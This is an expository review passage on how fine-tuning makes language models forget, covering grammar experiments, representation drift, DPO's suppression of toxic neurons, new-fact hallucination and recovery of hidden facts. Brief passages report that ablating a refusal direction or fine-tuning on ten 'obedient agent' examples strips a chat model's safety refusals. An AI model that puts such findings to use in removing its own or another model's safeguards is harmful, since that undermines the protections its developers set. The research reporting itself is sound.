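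### Which documents suffer

The average conflict between two gradients does not show which pretrained material a particular task will damage. In *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), Xisen Jin and Xiang Ren collected questions that an instruction-tuned model got wrong, fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each, and tried to predict which earlier examples that copy would then get wrong.

Jin and Ren (2024) extended the idea to whole tasks and pretraining text in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*. They fine-tuned 85 copies of OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, each on a different task, and measured how much each copy's loss rose on 141,876 pretraining documents. The results form a table with a row for each task and a column for each document.

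Most of this table follows a simple pattern in which forgetting is the product of two numbers, one for how damaging the task is and one for how fragile the document is. This pattern explained more than half of the variation in the OLMo models, and adding two more patterns of the same kind raised the share to at least 69%. Models therefore tend to forget the same documents whatever they learn. The additional patterns capture exceptions. For example, models forgot posts from the programming site Stack Overflow less when they learned summarization and more when they learned certain paraphrasing tasks. In a comparison on 19 tasks, three patterns explained over 88% of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models but about 65% in the newer OLMo 2, where forgetting depended more on the task.

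Similarity between task and document explained almost none of the forgetting. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, forgetting had a correlation of −0.05 with shared vocabulary and 0.06 with gradient overlap. Jin and Ren also multiplied each document's gradient by the actual change in the weights, which gives the slope term for the whole of fine-tuning, and found a correlation of −0.003. A gradient taken at one point is evidently a poor predictor of forgetting over a full training run. Curvature might predict it better, but they did not test this.

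Past forgetting was more informative. After fine-tuning a model on a new task, Jin and Ren measured the damage to 30 random documents or examples and used the table from earlier tasks to estimate the rest. For an instruction-tuned OLMo, they predicted which previously correct answers would turn wrong with an F1 score of 58, where 100 is perfect and random guessing scores 6.4. A predictor based on the meaning of the texts scored 55, but was usually less accurate when the new tasks differed in kind from those it had learned from.

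## Fast suppression of behaviour and slow drift of representations

Training moves the weights steadily in directions where the gradient is consistent, but it also makes them wander at random, because each step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples and the estimates vary. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yilin Luo, Jin Hwa Lee, Andrew Saxe and Antonio Sclocchi, November 2026) traces a different kind of forgetting to each movement. The steady movement quickly changes what a model writes, while the random movement changes its representations far more slowly.

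### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Luo and colleagues used an artificial language whose structure they knew in full, so that they could track exactly what a model kept and lost. Each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after four rounds the sequence is 16 tokens long. In the main experiment, every symbol has six possible pairs at each level, with one chosen at random. The six pairs are synonyms because they all stand for the same symbol. No pair belongs to two symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the 16 tokens to the starting symbol.

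They pretrained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on a million batches of these sequences. For fine-tuning, they kept three of the six pairs for each symbol at each level and deleted the other three. The fine-tuning data contained no new rules, and nothing in the loss explicitly penalized the old ones. This is like replacing "sofa" with "couch" throughout a body of English text. A model fine-tuned on that text should stop writing "sofa", but nothing in that training requires it to lose the word's meaning.

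The simplest of the three measures of forgetting was the share of deleted rules among those the model used in its own writing. The researchers sampled sequences from the model, worked out which rules had produced each one, and calculated this share at each level. It starts at about one half, because three of every six rules are due for deletion.

They measured representation drift by taking a sequence built from kept rules, replacing one pair with a deleted synonym, and comparing the model's final-layer activations for the two versions. A similarity of 1 means the model represents both pairs in the same way. As a baseline, they also substituted a different symbol. If the similarity for a deleted synonym falls to this baseline, the model treats the synonym as if it meant something else.

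The last measure was whether the model could still use deleted rules when reading. Luo and colleagues built sequences in which the rules leading directly to the final token had all been kept and every other rule had been deleted. The correct final token was therefore still permitted after fine-tuning, but the model could predict it well only by interpreting the deleted pairs before it.

### What disappeared first

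Early in fine-tuning, the share of deleted rules in the model's output fell from about one half to near zero and stayed there. The bottom level changed first and the top level last. The time needed grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level. For k = 3, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below, so the top level takes about five times as long as the bottom.

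Luo and colleagues attribute this order to gradient strength. A choice made near the top of the tree has only a weak statistical link to any particular token, so deleting it changes the next-token probabilities less and produces a smaller gradient. Their calculation assumes that the model's internal features stay fixed and only the final readout changes. A simplified network built on a similar assumption matched the real one at the bottom level but was too slow at the higher levels. The scaling at those higher levels is still not fully explained.

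The representations barely changed during this period. Similarity stayed close to 1, and the model still predicted final tokens after deleted rules almost as well as possible. Both measures began to worsen at about the same time, only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

The deleted rules were hard to elicit even though the fine-tuned model kept its representations. When Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it usually continued correctly, so it must have identified the symbol behind that half, but its continuation contained almost no deleted rules. Prompting a model with the kind of text it no longer produces can therefore fail to elicit more of that text, even when the model still interprets it correctly.

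Retraining on the full grammar brought the deleted rules back. When retraining began after the suppression but before the drift, the model recovered the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new network learned them. When it began after the drift, the model had this advantage only for the top-level rules.

Relearning also slowed while the representations were still intact. Continued fine-tuning made the deleted rules less and less probable, and retraining had to reverse this as well. At the bottom level, recovery always took longer than learning from scratch. The relearning results come from a single run, but they suggest a limit to Hetherington and Seidenberg's test, because slow relearning may reflect strong suppression rather than erasure.

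### Why the learning rate affects the two stages differently

Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size. One step therefore moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η, however large the gradient is. If the gradient keeps the same sign, these steps add up. If the sign is random, most of them cancel, and after 100 steps the weight has typically moved only about ten steps' worth. After t steps, the distance d is roughly

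steady gradient: d ≈ ηt, so t ≈ d/η

random gradient: d ≈ η√t, so t ≈ (d/η)²

If the learning rate is ten times lower, suppression therefore takes ten times as many steps and drift takes a hundred times as many. The table gives a hypothetical example.

| | Steps at η = 10⁻⁴ | Steps at η = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression of deleted rules | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Drift of their representations | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

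A lower learning rate η still reduces random movement if training continues until the behaviour has changed by the same amount. Suppression then takes c/η steps for some constant c, and the random movement over those steps reaches about η√(c/η) = √(cη). Reducing η to a tenth makes this movement about 3.2 times smaller, even though the run has ten times as many steps.

Luo and colleagues tested the prediction at three learning rates η, from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴. The three suppression curves coincided when plotted against the number of steps multiplied by η, and the three representation similarity curves did so when plotted against the number of steps multiplied by η². Late in training, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values grew as the square root of the number of steps, as expected for a random walk.

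Another possible explanation is that the loss keeps suppressing the deleted rules long after the model has stopped using them, which eventually distorts their representations. The researchers tested this by changing the loss to ignore any wrong token whose probability had fallen below about 1/3,000 of the top token's. The model then stopped suppressing the deleted rules further, but their representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before.

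Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can change how soon the model loses its pretrained representations, because it moves the weights away from their pretrained values. It has a large effect after about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. When this time was shorter than the drift would have taken, the model lost the representations sooner. With weaker decay, noise caused the loss first and the decay made little difference.

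A weak pull towards the pretrained weights delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong enough pull prevented it for the whole run. Neither changed how quickly the model stopped writing the deleted rules. Pulling equally on every weight hindered training less here than in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' experiment because suppressing the deleted rules required only small changes to the weights.

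### From the grammar to natural language

In a test on real text, Luo and colleagues pretrained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched randomly between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100. Its representations of French began to deteriorate after about 100 steps, when it started to encode French sentences much like shuffled versions of them. By the end of fine-tuning, a relevant French passage helped it predict the next English sentence only slightly more than unrelated French sentences did.

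Retraining on both languages gave a similar result. The model recovered its French almost immediately when retraining started from the checkpoint at step 100. Recovery from checkpoints at step 1,000 or later took nearly as long as teaching French to a model that had only seen English. The pattern was the same when English was removed instead, and when English was paired with Turkish, whose syntax is very different.

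The safe period was short, however. One hundred steps were about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of what the model had seen in pretraining. The two stages were orders of magnitude apart in the grammar experiment, but that gap does not appear in every model or kind of fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned larger models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use only one style of indentation or string formatting, they found a similar separation only "in limited cases".

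All these experiments narrowed the training data without adding anything new, whereas alignment fine-tuning also teaches new formats, refusals and sometimes facts. When Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level of the grammar, the activations soon became less sensitive to the symbols in the new rules, and their sensitivity recovered only as the model slowly learned those rules. The activations therefore changed early, without a long period of noise, but this measure tracks adaptation to the new grammar and cannot show that the old representations were gone. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) likewise attributes changes in the representations of familiar entities to localized interference when a model learns new facts.

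### Where base and aligned models keep their facts

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in released models in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They used activation patching to compare the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with versions that had gone through SFT alone or full alignment training. One of their examples pairs a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", with a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France", and the model has to say TRUE or FALSE after each.

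The procedure has three passes:

1. The model reads the true statement, and the researchers record its activations at every layer and token.
2. The model reads the false statement, and they record its activations again.
3. The model rereads the false statement, but they replace one activation with the corresponding one from the true statement.

If the replacement makes the model more likely to answer TRUE, that layer and token must carry information that the answer depends on. Repeating the third pass for every position and averaging over many pairs of statements produces a map of where the model handles these facts. In both base and aligned models, the important positions were the subject (the city), the object (the country) and the last token. In the Llama family, the base and aligned models' maps had a correlation of about 0.98 to 0.998 on all seven sets of statements.

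These correlations are less precise than they look. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of each map's range to zero and rounded the rest to ten levels, so the correlations mostly reflect whether the same few positions stand out. At some positions, the maps differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Patching between models showed more of a difference. Inserting a base model's activations into its aligned version almost always shifted the aligned model's answer towards TRUE, but patching in the reverse direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that alignment training preserves the old representations of knowledge and adds new ones. On this account, the aligned model's later layers can still use the base model's activations, but the base model's layers cannot always use the new ones because they were never trained to.

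Successful patching from the base model is only partial evidence that knowledge was not erased, because the inserted activation already contains what the base model retrieved. A right answer then shows that the aligned model's later layers can use that information, but its earlier layers might still have failed to retrieve the fact from their own weights. Better evidence that the knowledge survived is that the aligned models could usually judge the statements without patching, using information at the same positions as before.

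Du and colleagues also looked for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. This truthfulness direction was very similar in base and aligned models. On six sets of statements, a classifier built from the Llama base model's direction was applied to the aligned model's activations, and its accuracy was within four percentage points of a classifier built from the aligned model's own direction.

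The refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, changed much more. Removing the aligned Llama model's own refusal direction from its activations cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. The change was smaller in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, where removing the base model's direction still cut refusals from 85% to 13%. Training that greatly changes refusal but leaves the judgement of truth mostly intact could lower a knowledge score by making the model refuse questions it could still answer, although Du and colleagues did not test whether refusals accounted for any lost answers.

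### Toxic outputs that DPO bypasses

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines in more detail how a model can retain the ability to produce offensive language after training suppresses it. The researchers used DPO to train GPT-2 medium, an older and much smaller model, to prefer harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences over toxic ones. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

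Each layer of the model contains thousands of neurons, each of which responds to a particular pattern in the activations by adding a fixed vector to them. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose vectors make swear words and insults more likely. After DPO, these vectors and all the model's other weights were almost unchanged, with cosine similarities above 0.99 to their old values. Small changes in many earlier neurons shifted the activations just enough that the toxic neurons responded less.

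The researchers confirmed this by making seven of the toxic neurons ten times more sensitive, which raised the toxicity score to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO. The model could still write abuse, but DPO had trained it to avoid the activations that trigger abusive output.

The toxic neurons account for only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took four models without DPO and set the 256 neurons most closely linked to toxicity to their post-DPO activations. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. Doing the same for every neuron that DPO had moved away from toxicity, more than half of the total, reproduced at least 85% of it. The effect came from small shifts in activation across the model, and the neurons' vectors again stayed almost the same.

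Both studies fit the early stage in the grammar experiment, when a small change to the weights suppresses a behaviour without removing what supports it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL term in preference tuning keeps the changes small and spread out. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between training methods. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to increase or decrease its repetitiveness and its tendency to agree with the user, and tracked the small set of activation directions associated with each behaviour. The average overlap with the base model's directions was 0.94 after DPO but 0.75 after SFT, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular.

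Applying DPO after SFT did not move the directions back. Alignment training usually begins with SFT, as Olmo 3's did, so later preference tuning may keep whatever changes SFT made. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) also reports that SFT created many new internal features and suppressed some of the base model's, while reinforcement learning left most of the base model's features in place. But counts of new features depend on the method used to find them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that most of the features one common method identifies as unique to a chat model are artifacts of that method.

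### How much this says about rare knowledge

High similarity between activations can also hide changes in detail. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model separately on four tasks. The cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning never fell below 0.96. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 differ by 28% of that length, which may be enough to affect a finely encoded fact.

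Chopra then analysed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. In a late layer, the similarity between old and new features fell to 0.557 after training on logical inference and to 0.707 after training on refusals. The dictionary was built for the original model and may fit the fine-tuned one less well, which could account for some of the drop. Even so, individual features may have changed substantially despite the 0.96 figure.

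Du and colleagues tested mostly simple facts, for example that Dar es Salaam is in Tanzania, that ninety-six is larger than sixty-six, and that the Spanish word "bosque" means "forest". The model only has to recognize whether a statement is true, which is easier than naming a minor inventor's home town. Averaging over dozens or hundreds of statements also hides the loss of any one fact.

Patching is also limited because it can locate only knowledge that the model still uses. The SFT version of Mistral did very badly on negated Spanish translations, where it tended to call false statements true, and its map for that set had a correlation of −0.08 with the base model's. Du and colleagues reasonably treat this as a failure of the test, since patching cannot reveal much when the model already answers TRUE. But a model that had lost a rare fact could fail in the same way, so patching is least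 informative about facts whose retention is most uncertain.

The grammar has a different problem, which is that none of its rules is rare. Each of the 144 top-level rules appeared in about 900,000 of the 128 million pretraining sequences, whereas a language model may have seen a rare fact only a few times. Each deleted pair also had three synonyms that remained in the fine-tuning data, so the model kept using the symbol they shared. A fact such as an obscure birthplace may have no such support.

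The random-walk argument implies that noise also moves the weights that encode rare facts, but it does not predict how far those weights can move before the model loses a particular fact. If rare facts tolerate less movement than common ones, the model could lose them while tests on capital cities still show nearly perfect retention. Testing this in the grammar would require making some rules much rarer than others during pretraining, but Luo and colleagues gave every symbol's synonyms equal probability.

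## What learning new facts does to old ones

Alignment data can teach a model new facts as well as new behaviour. If a contractor's example answer gives the year a small-town museum opened, SFT trains the model to produce that year whether or not the base model knew it. Learning new facts can make a model worse at recalling facts it already knew, although part of the loss is reversible.

### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

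In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which questions Google's PaLM 2-S base model could answer. They put each question to the model in ten prompts, each with four random worked examples of the same type of question. For every prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

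| Category | Right answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right in all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right in some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Right only in random samples | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
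| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Some of the "unknown" facts may already have been in the weights, since the later *Inside-Out* study found that a model can encode an answer yet fail to produce it in 1,000 samples. But accuracy on unknown test questions never exceeded 3.2% after fine-tuning, so few of these facts can have been easy to elicit.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. They tested it on other questions, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown examples, and leaving those examples out made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned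 everything, and accuracy had fallen further the more unknown facts the data contained. A simple formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole dataset. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the data lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. The drop was about 0.3 points on types of question absent from the training data, so learning where a place is can slightly impair the model's recall of who founded a company.

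The damage is clearest when all the training questions come from one category. The table gives accuracy on two kinds of test question, at the best stopping point and after 50 passes.

| Training questions | Highly known test questions | Maybe known test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| Maybe known | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| Weakly known | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
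| Unknown | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |

After learning only unknown facts, the model wrongly answered more than 40% of the questions it had previously answered correctly with every prompt. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that it had learned to give answers with no basis in its own knowledge, which is a form of hallucination.

Researchers took a dataset in which the model didn't know half the facts and replaced the unknown answers with "I don't know". After training on it, the model answered 59% of questions at the best stopping point and 56% after 50 passes through the data, and 61.8% of its answers were correct at both points. It therefore got about 36% and then 34% of all questions right, compared with 43% and 39% when it trained on the unknown answers. The new labels made its answers more reliable, but the model also withheld some that it would otherwise have got right.

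### Factual forgetting

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* treats these errors as forgetting. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on held-out highly known facts. Accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. A control model trained only on known facts finished at 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, finished 11 to 12 points below their controls.

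The control, training on highly known facts alone, still cut accuracy on weakly known ones from about 16% to 5%, so new facts are not the only cause of forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easy facts makes a model worse at retrieving those it can barely recall.

They considered three explanations for the main effect. Training on unknown answers might teach a model to guess, new facts might use up its capacity, or they might interfere with old facts about similar subjects. To tell these apart, they taught the model which country each invented place was in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two intermediate sets mixed the two kinds of token. The results below are for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine between the base model's representations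 of the invented names and of real cities.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Recombined names with two identifier tokens | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Recombined names with one identifier token | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Learning a million new facts lowered performance on old facts by 39 points when the new facts used realistic names, but by no more than 4 when they used random identifiers, although the model learned both sets perfectly. A shortage of capacity should have caused similar losses in both cases. Guessing is harder to rule out, because a model could learn to guess only about names that look like cities.

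Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of memory in which each fact links a key, the representation of its subject, to an answer. When a training step teaches the model about a new subject j, the score of an answer y for an old subject h changes by

η · (effect on answer y) · (kⱼ · kₕ)

where η is the learning rate and kⱼ · kₕ is the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the two names have similar keys. The same lesson about Loc_fcfb46ee hardly affects Milan.

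In the original experiment, a KL penalty prevented most of the damage by keeping the model's output close to that of a snapshot taken after one pass through the known facts. With the penalty, the model lost only about 2 points on old facts and still learned nearly all the new ones.

### Spurious forgetting

None of this shows whether the lost facts are still in the weights. Zheng and colleagues found that their model recovered 96% of its old answers after brief retraining on other questions, and they call such a reversible drop "spurious forgetting". They describe performance as a combination of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a type of task. This is unrelated to alignment with human values.

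Analysis of the weights suggests that the first 150 steps of training on new people mostly undid the earlier question-answering training. Those steps changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier training, while later steps changed them along different ones, particularly in the lower layers. Keeping the lower layers fixed raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

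Safety behaviour showed a similar reversal. Ten examples that recast Llama-2-7B-Chat as an absolutely obedient agent cut its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to zero, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people, because ten refusals could teach a model to refuse almost anything, and a test of only harmful requests would not detect that.

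Saying that the model lost task alignment doesn't explain how learning new facts could cause the loss, especially since the old and new questions had the same form.

### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit and colleagues found one mechanism by varying the answers to the new facts. They pretrained a small transformer on 4,000 invented people, divided equally into sets A and B. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, one for each set, so if anyone in set A came from Boston, nobody in set B did.

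They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people, without showing it any of the old ones again. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When all the new answers came from B's half, recall of B held up well at first, but recall of A went through three phases:

1. Collapse: recall of A fell sharply before the model had learned most of the new facts.
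2. Recovery: as the model learned the new facts, much of its recall of A returned.
3. Erosion: recall of A then declined slowly and did not return.

In a transformer with the usual feed-forward layers, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93% and later eroded to 75%. In a version with only attention layers, recall fell further, to 12%. Even then, for 86% of the old facts, the right answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half. For a person from Boston, for example, the model still scored Boston above the other cities in that half, but it scored some city in B's half higher.

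### How a shared shift hides old facts

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler memory with two layers of weights. Each fact has a key

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1−α) · eᵢ

where μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a random direction belonging to one fact, and α sets how similar the keys are. In a language model, the shared part could come from the common wording of questions about birthplaces. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state, a normalization step rescales that state to a fixed length, and the second layer scores the possible answers.

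Early in fine-tuning, the model spreads its guesses about new people over both halves of the answers, although every right answer is in B's half. The corrections therefore have something in common, which is a push towards B's half. Any two keys overlap by about α, so this push moves every hidden state, old and new, in the same direction:

change in each old hidden state ≈ −α · (average error signal from the new facts)

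The states keep their relative positions, but the answers in B's half now score higher than those in A's. When the new answers come from both halves, the pushes mostly cancel and recall does not collapse.

Normalization makes the shift stronger at first and later reverses it. Suppose the part of a hidden state that identifies one fact has length 3, and a shared shift of length 4 is added at right angles to it. The total length is 5, so rescaling to length 1 leaves 0.6 for the individual part and 0.8 for the shift. Without the shift, the individual part would have length 1 after rescaling.

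At the start, this helps the model learn the new facts, because their individual parts point to wrong answers and shrinking them reduces the error. Once those parts point to the right answers, shrinking them does harm, and training pulls the shift back. In the simplified equations, the shift grows when

σ · m_shared > s · m_individual

and shrinks when the inequality is reversed. Here s is the length of the shift and σ that of the individual part. Each m measures how strongly one of these directions favours the right answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions. At first m_individual is negative and m_shared positive, so the shift grows. The shared direction can select the right half but not the right answer within it, so m_shared soon falls to about zero. When m_individual turns positive, the shift starts to shrink, and the hidden facts of A reappear.

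The individual parts take longer to learn because each new fact contributes only 1/n of the average error, where n is the number of new facts. In the simulations, n was 128 and α was 0.5, so an error common to all the new facts acted on each hidden state 64 times as strongly as an error specific to one fact.

Erosion comes from the random parts of the keys. By chance, each old key resembles some new keys slightly more than others, so each old hidden state also moves a little in its own direction. No term in the equations reverses these movements, and they accumulate as long as the new facts produce errors. When the memory returned a wrong answer for a fact from A, it returned the most similar new key's answer twice as often as a random new key's.

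The simulations confirmed that the full sequence occurs only when all three conditions are present. When the keys were less similar, or the new answers came from both halves, old facts were lost only gradually. Without normalization, recall of old facts collapsed and never recovered.

The two kinds of loss also respond differently to attempts to prevent them. Blocking the shared shift throughout training prevented the collapse, but the memory's recall of A's facts after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without the block. Replaying 16 of A's 128 facts raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

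### Bringing the old facts back

In the small transformer, Palit and colleagues removed the shift directly. For each attribute, they calculated the average change in answer scores from fine-tuning across the people in set A, and subtracted it from every person's scores. This eliminated the collapse and left only a slow decline. The result is strong evidence that the facts had survived, because the model could not have learned where any one person was born from an average over 2,000 people.

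In an earlier paper, *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable while recall of facts about previously learned people collapsed, and they reproduced the collapse in a small network with no attention. They concluded that new facts corrupt the associations stored in feed-forward layers. Palit and colleagues also found that the weights controlling where attention goes accounted for little of the shift. But the recovery shows that a change in the stored associations can hide a fact without destroying it.

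The researchers' last experiment used OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model that could answer 87% of 422 test questions about real facts. They fine-tuned it on new facts whose answers did not overlap with the old ones. One run used facts about invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. The other used the manufacturers of real but little-known products.

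To reverse the damage, the researchers took the total change in each weight matrix since the start of fine-tuning and removed its strongest component. The table shows the percentage of facts recalled with and without this edit.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, edited | New facts, as trained | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
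| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. When both versions had learned 34% of the product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 73%.

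By step 400 of the product run, the model had lost 32 points on the old facts, and the edit restored 24 of them, so most of the loss was reversible. However, the edit is weaker evidence that the old facts survived than the subtraction of average scores is. Finding the strongest component requires the original weights, so removing it restores a little of the original model, possibly including information about particular facts.

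Recall recovered without an edit only when the new facts were about invented people. Palit and colleagues attribute this to how predictable the answers are. A product's type helps predict its manufacturer, as a car model helps predict the carmaker, so the shared direction stays useful and training never removes it. Randomly assigned employers can't be predicted from invented names. The two sets of facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

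### How far alignment data meet these conditions

Ordinary SFT data include facts the base model does not know. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) proposes rebuilding such datasets so the example answers require only what the base model already knows. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 had already tried to match their instruction data to the model's pretraining knowledge. How much a model learns from the remaining unknown facts depends on how long it trains. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer about half the questions on its unknown training facts after only three passes through the data. The damage varied widely between tests. Qwen2.5-32B lost 74 points on one set of questions, but only about 10 and 3 on two others.

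The effect was small in the most realistic test. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples and tested it on 229 facts it had known well beforehand. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.9% after three passes, then fell to 79.5% after five. The final score was only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below the starting point, though it was 7.4 points below the peak.

Instruction tuning seems to meet some of the conditions for the shared shift, because every standard transformer has normalization and chat prompts share enough wording that their keys probably overlap. But general instruction data cover many subjects, so their answers are unlikely to cluster in one region as the answers in B's half did. They look more like the new facts with answers from both halves, which caused slow erosion without a collapse. Nobody has measured the shared shift during ordinary instruction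 tuning, and Gekhman and colleagues left the effect of unknown facts in DPO to future work.

Safety data may come closer to producing a collapse, because thousands of different requests can share nearly the same refusal. A request's harmfulness also predicts the refusal, much as a type of product predicts its manufacturer, so training might never reverse the shift. This extrapolates from experiments on facts, since Palit and colleagues did not train any model to refuse.

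## Changes in answer format and in the task the model assumes

A fine-tuned model can also fail a test because it carries out the wrong task. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and later learned to sort questions from Yahoo by topic. Before the later training, it correctly answered "entailment" for a pair of sentences, meaning that the second follows from the first. Afterward, it answered "Health and Wellness" for the same pair. That answer comes from the Yahoo task, so it does not show whether the model can still judge entailment.

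### Inferring the task before performing it

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed a general explanation for such errors in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). They suggest that a model infers the task from the prompt and then performs it. In their account, fine-tuning biases this inference towards tasks like those in the new data, while the old skill stays in the weights. Sun and colleagues report that the 2024 paper tested this on synthetic data and small transformers. Palit and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that a different prompt can restore a lost ability.

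Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a formula that separates the two steps. In simplified form, it is

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) · P(answer | task, prompt)

where the sum runs over all the tasks the prompt might be asking for. The table applies it to an invented model that judges pairs of sentences and has three possible answers. It assumes that the model is never right when it infers the wrong task.

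| | Chance of inferring the right task | Chance of a right answer once it does | Overall chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| After, with biased inference | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| After, with the skill erased | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Accuracy well below chance is a reason to suspect a change in the answer format or the assumed task before suspecting lost knowledge. A model that has lost the skill but still recognizes the task can guess and be right about a third of the time. Misreading the task brings accuracy below that, even when the model has kept the skill.

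*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes a controlled experiment in which an old skill survived fine-tuning. The researchers pretrained a model to count one symbol and then fine-tuned it to count another. With a small learning rate, the model still attended to the original symbol, and slight retraining restored the original skill. In some of the experiments, a larger learning rate changed the computation itself.

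Jiang and colleagues looked for a representation of the inferred task inside four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They first gave a model worked examples with shuffled answers, which usually made it fail. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on correct examples, to see which heads restored the right answer. The sum of the average outputs of the ten most influential heads is a "function vector", which represents the task.

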